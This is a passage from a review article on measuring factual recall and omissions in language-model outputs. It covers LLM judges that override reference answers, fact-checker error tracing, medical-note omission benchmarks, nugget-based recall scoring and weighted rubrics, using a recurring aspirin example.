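The first judge had to guess the instruction's requirements, an extreme handicap. Its feedback led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had already met. In a more realistic follow-up on 300 responses, the judge had the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

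The paper explains these results with a theory of regulation from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81, but only 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the quantitative predictions failed. The predictions are in a private repository, so readers can't yet confirm their dates. Showing the judge the source still had a measured benefit with all three judges and in all eleven parts of the claim collection, but the theory is a poor guide to how large that benefit will be on a new task.

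### When the judge trusts its memory instead

A judge can have the right evidence and still rely on its prior knowledge instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking questions from four data sets and replacing each reference answer with a wrong one. For example, the reference answer to a question about the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might become "Paris". Judges had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, so a judge that followed the reference would do equally well with the original and swapped versions.

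The older of the two GPT models in the table failed this test badly. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy, and each range covers the four data sets.

| Judge | Loss when the new key is the same kind of thing | Loss when it is a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 42.1 to 52.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 12.2 |

A judge can reasonably reject "Paris" as the name of a goalkeeper, so the first column, where the key names, for example, another person, is the fairer test. GPT-4o still often rejected answers that matched the key in that column.

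The judges could follow a key when they agreed with it. When Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the new key, the loss almost disappeared. Otherwise, the loss was larger when the new key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model may have weaker beliefs.

A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss in every comparison, but the loss never fell below 18 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss in seven of eight comparisons. But the version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost much less than the ordinary version, so reasoning isn't always harmful.

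The study covers short factual questions, and a passage of evidence may affect a judge differently from an answer key. But the same problem could easily affect a check of the aspirin answer. A judge trained on decades of articles recommending aspirin might keep accepting the recommendation even when given a trial that found no benefit. An evaluator can test for this by changing a fact in the source and checking whether the verdict changes.

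### Finding where a checker fails

A wrong verdict can come from missing evidence or from a poor reading of good evidence, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show which. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each stage of an automatic fact-checker. They used one fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and 293 claims from three public collections.

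One claim was that Labor Day is "incapable" of honoring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday does honor them. The judge correctly explained that this refuted the claim but entered the verdict "supported". An automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. The final verdict was wrong even though the search had found the evidence needed to refute the claim.

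Pavlíček and colleagues ran the checker on small stores containing only the evidence human annotators had selected, and again on full collections of Wikipedia passages and archived web pages. The table covers errors on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
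| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but did not pass it to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The judge had all of it | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With small stores, the main problem arose after the search, either in the judge's reading or in the rules applied to its verdict. With full collections, the main problem was missing evidence, seen in 65 of 90 errors. For the web claims in the full collections, "had all of it" means only that the judge received something from every cited page, so the search may also have caused some of those 20 errors. A missing page doesn't prove that the search caused an error, since another page might have been good enough.

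Letting the model decide what to search for next and when to stop did not solve the problem. With small stores, it took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. With the full collections, the single-search system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate versions that Pavlíček and colleagues tried there reliably recovered more than a few points.

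The automatic rules also caused errors. One was supposed to check who had said something, but it treated the noun "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue going to states. On the web claims with small stores, the rules together reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. The final score doesn't show the rules' effect, so an evaluator can see it only if the system saves the evidence the judge received and the judge's verdict before the rules changed it.

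The balance between these errors may differ for a stronger model. The researchers had also already used the same 293 claims while developing the system. Small differences mean little here, because 20 verdicts changed when they ran one version twice on the small stores with identical requests.

### A perfect score with the bleeding left out

Suppose an editor uses the verdicts to repair the aspirin answer. The recommendation goes, because guidelines contradict it, and so does the promise of a longer life. The heart-attack claim gets the qualification it needed:

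> The ASPREE trial compared aspirin with a placebo in more than 19,000 older adults. Slightly fewer people on aspirin had heart attacks, but the difference could be due to chance. Cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death at this age.

Every claim in the answer is now true, so its factual precision is 100%, but it still doesn't mention the bleeding. A finer splitter, a longer search or a better judge would not change the score. Only a check of factual recall would detect the omission.

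## Finding missing facts when the source text is available

When a model summarizes a document, the document contains every fact the summary could have included. A checker can therefore split the document into facts and look for each one in the summary, which is the claim-by-claim method in reverse. This also works for a doctor's note if there is a transcript of the consultation. An answer to an open question has no single such source, so its list of reference facts has to come from elsewhere.

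Reiter points out in *Dont ignore omissions!* that a summary is supposed to leave facts out, so the checker first has to decide which facts the reader needs, and that takes knowledge of the field. Researchers have paid little attention to omissions. Reiter searched the papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, and found 64 about hallucination (false statements by a model) and one about omission.

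### The harm from omissions

Reiter also writes that models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of 100 real medical cases, and that 76% of these were omissions. The 76% figure, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), is a share of errors rather than responses, and a single response can contain several errors.

Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more counted as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a harmful commission. Across 31 models, omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors and 50.2% of all harmful errors. The best model made a severely harmful error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in about 22%.

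Choosing actions at random gave 63.9%, compared with the 76.6% above, so most of the imbalance comes from the cases themselves, which offer more chances to leave out something vital than to recommend something dangerous. In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

They also measured completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. The best model did this in 67.1% of cases. Scores on LMArena, a public voting site, correlated with the paper's overall safety measure (0.64), but no outside benchmark, including LMArena, correlated significantly with completeness. If that holds more widely, developers can't use preference votes to tell whether a model leaves things out.

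*IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical omissions with a pre-registered analysis plan, similarly found that all six models scored higher for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for harm by commission (at most 0.61). The grader was Opus, and one of the six models tested was also an Opus model.

### Why a gap is hard to find

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a very easy omission test, one that a short program could pass perfectly. Each model saw an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

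Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 of 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into the poems instead of deleting lines, three of the models found them with an F1 of about 99.5%. The same three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deleted lines.

One proposed explanation for why models miss deleted lines involves attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. For each position, the model computes a "key", a list of numbers that other positions can match against. The better the match, the more information flows from that position. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no keys to match.

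To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores for the three models rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, from 40.2% to 62.1% and from 35.5% to 52.1%. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. An evaluator can't use such markers, since placing them requires knowing where the gaps are.

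All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The project's leaderboard, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 in June 2026. A results aggregator, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, gives later scores for an even older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pipeline labelled as producing code. It scored 98.6% on poetry, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code changes. The aggregator is a weak source, but the result makes sense, because a model that writes a comparison program doesn't have to notice the gap itself. It is unclear how well models from late 2026 do without writing code.

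*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed answer keys with items deliberately added or removed. Smaller models detected added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A stronger model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for added items but only 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. A reviewer can read and question an added item, but must think of a missing item before noticing that it is absent.

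### Building notes with one known omission

AbsenceBench tests whether models can find deleted lines when they are given the original text. Finding omissions in medical notes is harder, because a note rewords and condenses the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The lead author is at Composo, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it uses one of the tested judges in its own production evaluation. The team released the benchmark, the prompts and every judgement, so others can check the work.

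The study concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. One way to test for omissions is to compare the draft with a note written by a clinician. Fox and colleagues audited 98 such reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. Other discrepancies turned a guess into a diagnosis, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite finding. Some of the missing facts were surely left out deliberately, since a good note can be short, but the gaps make these notes a poor standard for detecting omissions.

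So the team built its own key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three other model calls criticized the list. On consultations the team had written itself, this recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists.
2. The team used the list to repair the reference note. The repaired note is the clean twin.
3. Two models from different families graded the importance of each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, following written rules. Where they disagreed, the lower grade stood.
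4. The team removed one fact from the note, and a panel of models checked that it was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

The fourth step failed surprisingly often. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel. The team therefore also built notes that kept part of the fact.

The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and a clean version of it. The flawed note is missing a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered one in the other 202. Fox and colleagues used 495 of the pairs for their main results. The clean versions aren't perfect, since 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check and the team kept them.

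### Ranking a pair and flagging a single note

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. In paired scoring, the judge grades the flawed note and its clean twin separately, and the evaluator checks which grade is lower:

paired score = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half the ties) / all pairs

One judge gave the flawed note a lower grade in 27% of the omission pairs and the same grade in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

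In a clinic, however, the judge must decide whether to flag a single note, with no clean version available for comparison. Its detection rate therefore has to be weighed against its false-alarm rate. The judge with the paired score of 0.585 flagged 4.7% of the notes with omissions and 5.7% of the clean ones. It could not detect omissions in single notes, despite a slight ability to rank paired ones.

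The team tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: the judge checked the note only for faithfulness to the transcript or also for completeness, gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and was asked once or eight times. All eight used the same model, which had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows four of the designs.

| Judge design | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
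|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful? Yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithful and complete? Yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithful and complete? Score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithful and complete? Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight, paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking about completeness mostly made the yes/no judges report problems more often in all outputs. Using eight votes instead of one raised the omission score by at most 0.05.

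Rewording the prompts also made little difference. Composo's own judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6% and left the false-alarm rate at 12.1%, the only case where new wording helped with no measured downside. The team also used an optimization program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts, test them on examples and keep the versions that scored better, but the gains disappeared on consultations outside those examples.

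When Fox and colleagues switched two of the designs to a Gemini model, both still did far better on added or altered facts than on omissions. But one of them flagged about 20% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, which none of the eight had managed. The Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

Physicians may not share this weakness. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.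 Because the study had only four flawed replies and used a different task, it is weak evidence that people and models differ. It is better evidence that physicians miss most errors of both kinds when they review drafts.

### Turning "what is missing?" into presence checks

The open question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to check. The solution is to ask a long series of closed questions instead, such as "Does the note mention the allergy to clindamycin?" Reiter traces the general idea to the Pyramid method of 2004, in which people checked summaries against a list of content.

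For the repaired aspirin answer, the checker would take the list of findings from the ASPREE paper on cardiovascular events and bleeding, look for each one in the answer, and mark "aspirin raised the rate of major bleeding" as absent.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for medical notes:

1. One model call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
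2. A second stage drops duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge marks each remaining fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the pipeline looks again at those marked absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

On a held-out part of the benchmark, the fourth step's rule about critical facts caught more of the notes with omissions than the usual approach, which flags any note whose factual recall falls below a threshold. The rule caught 20.6% of them and the threshold caught 7.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. One missing fact out of 38 lowers recall by only 2.6 percentage points, and recall varies by more than that among clean notes because they legitimately leave out minor facts.

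Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. When an ordinary judge received the finished list but still gave a single score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.699 when the judge also reasoned at length. Separate verdicts on each fact, from a list of about the same length, gave 0.786.

The second version uses a single model call. One of GEPA's rewritten prompts has the judge list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each, but GEPA had tested it without allowing enough reasoning to do this. When Fox and colleagues allowed long reasoning, the same prompt worked. The judge gave nearly all clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so they flagged any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times and took the majority verdict.

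| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more problems and costs less, but someone then has to reread the whole note to find what is wrong. The pipeline points its user directly to the clindamycin allergy. Neither method can be adjusted to match the other. A stricter cut-off for the single prompt lowers its detection rate to 14.3%, and extending the pipeline to supporting facts makes it flag 35.7% of clean notes.

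Fox and colleagues present the two versions as independent routes to the same repair, which is a bit generous. An ordinary prompt asking about faithfulness and completeness, given the same room to reason, ranked held-out pairs just as well as the evolved one (0.670 against 0.669). Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary prompt could also flag single notes, and they chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

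The evaluation may also be circular, because the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the team created them. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-checking method, which used different prompts and another model to list the facts, still reached a paired score of 0.801. A physician coauthor also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which was which, and sided with the pipeline every time. The same physician agreed less with the pipeline's grading. Of ten facts it had called critical, the physician at first agreed on one, and on six after discussion, though all ten mattered clinically.

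Presence checks also do little to catch false additions, since an invented symptom doesn't make any listed fact absent. The pipeline's paired score on added or altered facts was 0.661, below all eight ordinary designs, so it also needs a faithfulness judge. The single prompt doesn't have this weakness and scored 0.978.

The team also tested the pipeline and the single prompt on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, which are messier than constructed ones. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the 87 notes and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would have to set a cut-off using its own notes, then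 work out how far to trust a flag at the resulting rates.

Another kind of detector avoids large models altogether, so it needs much less computing power. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues describe one, EmbedKDECheck, in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (EMNLP 2025). It uses a small language-processing model to turn the source and the summary into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and then applies anomaly detection, which finds items that don't fit a pattern. They tested it on a French data set validated by medical experts and call its performance "satisfactory" compared with three detectors that use GPT models. One of the three is G-Eval, which uses a model to score a text on several general qualities. G-Eval had a paired score of only 0.568 on omissions in the tests by Fox and colleagues, so matching it would not show that a detector is good at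 finding omissions.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

How often both versions catch an omission depends heavily on how much of the fact remains in the note. The single prompt flagged 53.3% of notes where no trace remained, 27.9% where a fragment remained, and 7.0% of the 57 notes that still stated the fact in full somewhere else, which is about the same as the prompt's false-alarm rate. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes.

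In one case, the doctor finds something important on examination, and the clean note records it in both the examination section and the doctor's conclusions. The flawed note leaves it out of the examination section, which now reads as if the result was normal. A presence check tests only whether the finding appears anywhere in the note, so it correctly returns "yes" for the flawed note.

Whether this counts as an omission depends largely on how people use the note, since a doctor who reads to the end will find the fact. Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, so a doctor who reads only the examination section will be misled. Flagging nothing seems right to me for a summary that everyone reads in full, but not for a medical record that a hurried colleague searches by heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking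 each section separately for the facts that belong there, but they haven't tested this yet.

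## Finding missing facts in answers to open questions

When somebody asks whether a healthy 75-year-old should take aspirin, the evaluator has to decide what the answer should contain, because no transcript or article determines it. Making that decision is much of the difficulty.

### Counting facts without a list

One approach avoids the decision by counting. Jerry Wei and colleagues, who built the claim checker SAFE, also proposed a score called F1@K, which gives an answer full recall once it contains K supported facts. If S is the number of supported claims in the answer, then:

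recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K combines this figure with precision in the same way as any other F1 score.

The repaired aspirin answer, which never mentions bleeding, makes three claims, all true. If K is 5, its precision is 1, its recall at K is 0.6 and its F1@5 is 0.75. Suppose an editor adds that ASPREE enrolled people in Australia and the United States and that median follow-up was 4.7 years. The answer now has five supported claims and an F1@5 of 1, but it still doesn't mention bleeding. The score would also be 1 if the editor had instead added one claim about bleeding and one about the guidelines.

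Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, point out that the score can't identify a missing fact because the formula uses only the number of facts. K, the target number, is also hard to choose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, object that a fixed K overstates coverage on simple questions and understates it on complex ones. Some evaluators set K to the median number of claims in the answers from a group of models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, note that K then depends on the models being tested, so it is low if their answers are short.

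### Where the reference facts come from

To identify missing facts, an evaluator needs a list of the facts a good answer should include. Experts can write this list by reading relevant documents, but this is slow. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Great Nugget Recall* that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of up to 20 facts. Editing a list drafted by a model took them about an hour, but Pradeep and colleagues suspect that the draft influenced which facts the assessors included.

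Another way to list the facts an answer should contain is to pool several answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues did this for FactRBench, a collection of 1,096 questions. For 649 of them, they asked four models to answer, split the answers into facts and kept the facts that a web search supported. For the other 447, they took facts from popular answers on Reddit forums such as r/askscience. Both kinds of list average more than 60 facts.

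GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts on the lists from models but only 17% of those on the lists from Reddit. The 77% is inflated because GPT-4o helped write the model lists, but Mistral-123B, which didn't, also dropped from 67% to 17%. Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that people's answers vary much more than models' do. The two kinds of list also cover different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list. A recall of 17% doesn't necessarily mean that an answer left out 83% of what mattered.

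Evaluators can also collect documents with a search engine and extract a list of facts from them, as Jafari and colleagues do. This avoids relying on what a few models or forum users mentioned, but the search results limit the quality of the list. In a fourth method, a model researches the question on the web and drafts the list, which people then revise. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build GAMUT, a test of factual completeness.

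The facts have to make sense on their own, whichever method supplies the text. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE's splitter reduced a passage about gold to "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", leaving out the condition that demand for gold jewelry disappears. Four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE extracted and judged 12.7% of them incomplete, about half of those because of a missing condition. The splitter also missed relations between sentences, such as one event causing another.

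VeriFact, built by Liu and colleagues, adds a repair step. Three models look for incomplete facts and missing relations, and the system tries to repair any problem that at least one of them flags. On a set of answers chosen because they were hard to split into facts, GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's facts incomplete, compared with 41.7% for the best earlier system. When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, about a quarter of the verdicts changed, and fewer facts were judged to be supported.

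### Vital and optional facts

In 2003, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search systems, used lists of facts to grade answers to questions that called for more than a name or date. An assessor read the relevant documents and wrote down the facts, called nuggets, that an answer could contain. The assessor marked nuggets as vital if a good answer had to include them, and later checked every system's answer for each nugget.

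Pradeep and colleagues automated these steps in a program called AutoNuggetizer:

1. A model picks out documents related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads them in turn and updates a list of up to 30 short facts.
3. It labels each fact "vital" or "okay", where "okay" means useful but optional, and the program keeps the top 20.
4. It marks whether an answer gives each fact full support, partial support or no support.

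One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. One answer was that they sold captives to Europeans for economic benefit. GPT-4o marked "captured and sold slaves to Europeans" as fully supported, but "exchanged slaves for firearms" as only partly supported. Similarly, the answer that aspirin "can have side effects" would partly support the fact about major bleeding.

The main score ignores optional facts and gives no credit for partial support:

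vital recall = vital facts with full support / all vital facts

To test the program, Pradeep and colleagues compared its scores with those of NIST assessors for 45 sets of answers, each produced by one system. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the assessors edited draft lists and marked the answers themselves, τ between the automatic and human rankings of the systems was 0.887. If there are no ties, about 94% of system pairs were in the same order in both rankings. When the assessors wrote the lists from scratch, τ was 0.727, though this comparison covered 20 questions rather than 36.

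Agreement on a single question was much weaker. With the edited lists, the average τ within a question was 0.490, which means about 75% of pairs were in the same order. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o only did the marking, using the assessors' lists. As with rankings based on votes, the average hides errors on individual answers, and Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic method inadequate for diagnosing those errors. If the aim is to find what one medical answer left out, a person should at least edit the list.

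GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. On the same edited lists, it marked 27.2% of the facts as fully supported and 18.7% as partially supported, while the assessors marked 35.6% and 6.6%. This lowers all the scores, because partial support earns no credit, but it doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

### Comparing an answer with background texts

Dejl and colleagues start from a set of background texts that should contain everything the answer needs but may also include irrelevant detail. They score each answer on factual recall, the share of the relevant facts in those texts that it covers. They tested three ways to identify which facts an answer covers and which it misses.

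The entailment method splits the answer and the texts into single statements, discards irrelevant ones and asks a model whether one statement entails another, meaning that it guarantees the other's truth. A fact counts as covered if some statement in the answer entails it. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of statements. With 10 statements from the answer and 40 from the texts, the method requires 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 comparisons.

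In the question-and-answer method, a model writes questions about the material, such as "Did aspirin change the rate of major bleeding?" The model answers each question once from the background texts and once from the answer under test, then compares the two replies. This takes fewer comparisons because the model only compares replies to the same question.

The third method is direct prompting. The model receives the user's question, the texts and the answer together, and lists the facts that the answer covers and those it omits.

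Direct prompting did surprisingly well. Dejl and colleagues checked the output for 50 examples by hand and found that direct prompting was fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question-and-answer method and 48% for entailment. They think entailment does worse because the model is given each pair of statements without the surrounding text. The longer methods also have more stages where errors can occur. Direct prompting may also do better because it returns less detailed lists, which leaves fewer items to get wrong.

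The direct prompt calls for two lists of facts, which is closer to a presence check than to a single verdict. This may explain why it worked even though judges have trouble when asked whether anything is missing. Its results depended more on the choice of model than those of the question-and-answer method. On longer texts, it sometimes failed to recognize a fact that the answer worded differently.

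*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) reports the opposite result on a narrower task, matching an existing list of reference facts to an answer. The system splits the answer into facts. For each reference fact, it selects likely matches, first by similar wording and then by similar meaning. A model then checks whether any of them, alone or together, entail the reference fact.

The selection helps with names. One example calls the director Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", which a search for his surname would miss. It also mentions a "Bergman Jr.", whom a surname search would mistake for the Ingmar Bergman on the reference list.

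The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether an answer contains a reference fact. The single prompt and LongRecall both used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions in the first two data sets call for lists of people or things, while ExpertQA has paragraphs on specialist subjects.

| Data set | Matching by wording | Single prompt | LongRecall |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| RoMQA | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
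| ExpertQA | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

On the first two, the single prompt did worse than looking for the same names. The prompt listed all the reference facts next to all the facts from the answer, and the model often matched a reference fact to itself. RoMQA questions have 108 correct answers on average, so the prompt could be very long.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one may do better. The labels treated as correct in the table also came from a model, Llama 3.3. Ardestani and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 80 pairs from each of two data sets and found good agreement. One prompt is probably enough for the five facts on the aspirin list, but separate checks look safer for a list of a hundred.

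### Giving important facts more weight

Simple recall weights every fact on the list equally. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives each fact a weight of 3 or 1, and replaces the reference fact that the trial exists with the trial's dosage.

| Reference fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Aspirin did not extend life free of dementia and disability | 3 |
| It did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease | 3 |
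| It raised the rate of major bleeding | 3 |
| Guideline committees advise against starting it routinely | 3 |
| The dose in the trial was 100 mg a day | 1 |

Weighted recall is the total weight of the listed facts in the answer divided by the total weight of the list, which is 13 here. An answer that omits only the dose scores 12/13, or 0.92, while one that omits only the bleeding scores 10/13, or 0.77. Both answers have an unweighted recall of 0.8.

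The repaired answer with perfect precision scores 0 if partial support earns no credit, because its remark about heart attacks only partly covers the fact about cardiovascular disease and it contains none of the other facts. With half credit for partial support, it would score 1.5/13, or 0.12.

Jafari and colleagues have a model set the weights. It rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly the fact helps to answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

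weight = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

The evaluator chooses α and β. If both are 1, a fact about bleeding with ratings of 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and a fact about dosage with ratings of 3 and 2 has a weight of 0.75.

The six models tested, most of them small, covered a few very important facts better than the full list. The paper also concludes that models generally do much better on precision than on recall. Its figures for biographies and for a varied set of writing tasks support this, but on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. No model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1%, because a claim failed whenever the retrieved pages didn't support it, even if it was true.

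In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores change when an answer loses its most important fact. They took answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o remove that fact from each. Some questions had a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, and others were open, such as a request for a biography.

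| Score | Single-answer questions, before and after | Open questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 82.6% → 82.8% | 83.6% → 83.6% |
| Recall of all reference facts | 27.7% → 19.1% | 24.4% → 18.6% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% → 27.5% | 40.9% → 29.9% |
| Answers missing at least one vital fact | 54.3% → 68.1% | 87.2% → 91.2% |

Precision hardly moved, as expected. Recall of vital facts fell most, especially on questions with a single answer. The rule in the last row would work poorly for detecting omissions in answers to open questions, because it flagged 87% of the answers before any facts were removed. For a biography, the model labeled about ten facts as vital, and few answers contained all of them. A similar rule worked better on medical notes, where the transcript limited which facts could be on the list.

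Someone still has to decide which facts are vital, and models tend to apply that label more readily than people do. AutoNuggetizer labeled 72.5% of its facts vital across all the TREC questions, while NIST assessors labeled about 60% of theirs vital on a smaller set of questions. The pipeline for medical notes had the same tendency. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from, but say that settling this would require alignment with users' preferences.

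Different users would assign different weights. A pharmacist might give the dose a weight of 3, which would make the total 15 and give both incomplete aspirin answers 12/15, or 0.8. Leaving out bleeding would then carry no extra penalty. An evaluator can ask several assessors whether each fact is vital and base its weight on how many say yes, as Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed in 2006. The evaluator can also compute the scores with two or three plausible sets of weights. If a different answer scores higher under some of them, the result depends on a judgement about importance, and the evaluator should report that.

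### Open-ended sets and ordered steps

Answers to some questions can't be graded against a list of required facts. Liu and colleagues removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" from FactRBench because no list could contain every acceptable answer. GAMUT keeps questions with many acceptable answers by using a more flexible kind of rubric.

Its rubrics have two levels. The first describes the structure of a good answer, which can include single facts, relationships, lists where every item is required, lists where any few items are enough, and steps that must come in order. Fixed rules then turn this structure into the second level, a set of yes/no checks for the judge.

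Suppose a good answer should name some dishes that use a certain ingredient, and the rubric lists seven. The rules produce one important check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and a less important check for each dish. Naming two dishes meets the main requirement, and naming more earns extra credit. For a history of how an everyday object reached its modern form, the rules produce a check for each step and another for the order. An answer that includes every step but in the wrong order would fail only the check on order.

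The judge can also mark an item as partly met or contradicted. Within each level of importance, the score is:

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

If an answer meets six of ten checks and misses four, it scores 0.6. If it contradicts one of those four, the score falls to (6 − 2) / (6 + 3 + 2), or 0.36. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. The final score gives 60% of the weight to critical checks, 30% to valuable ones and 10% to background.

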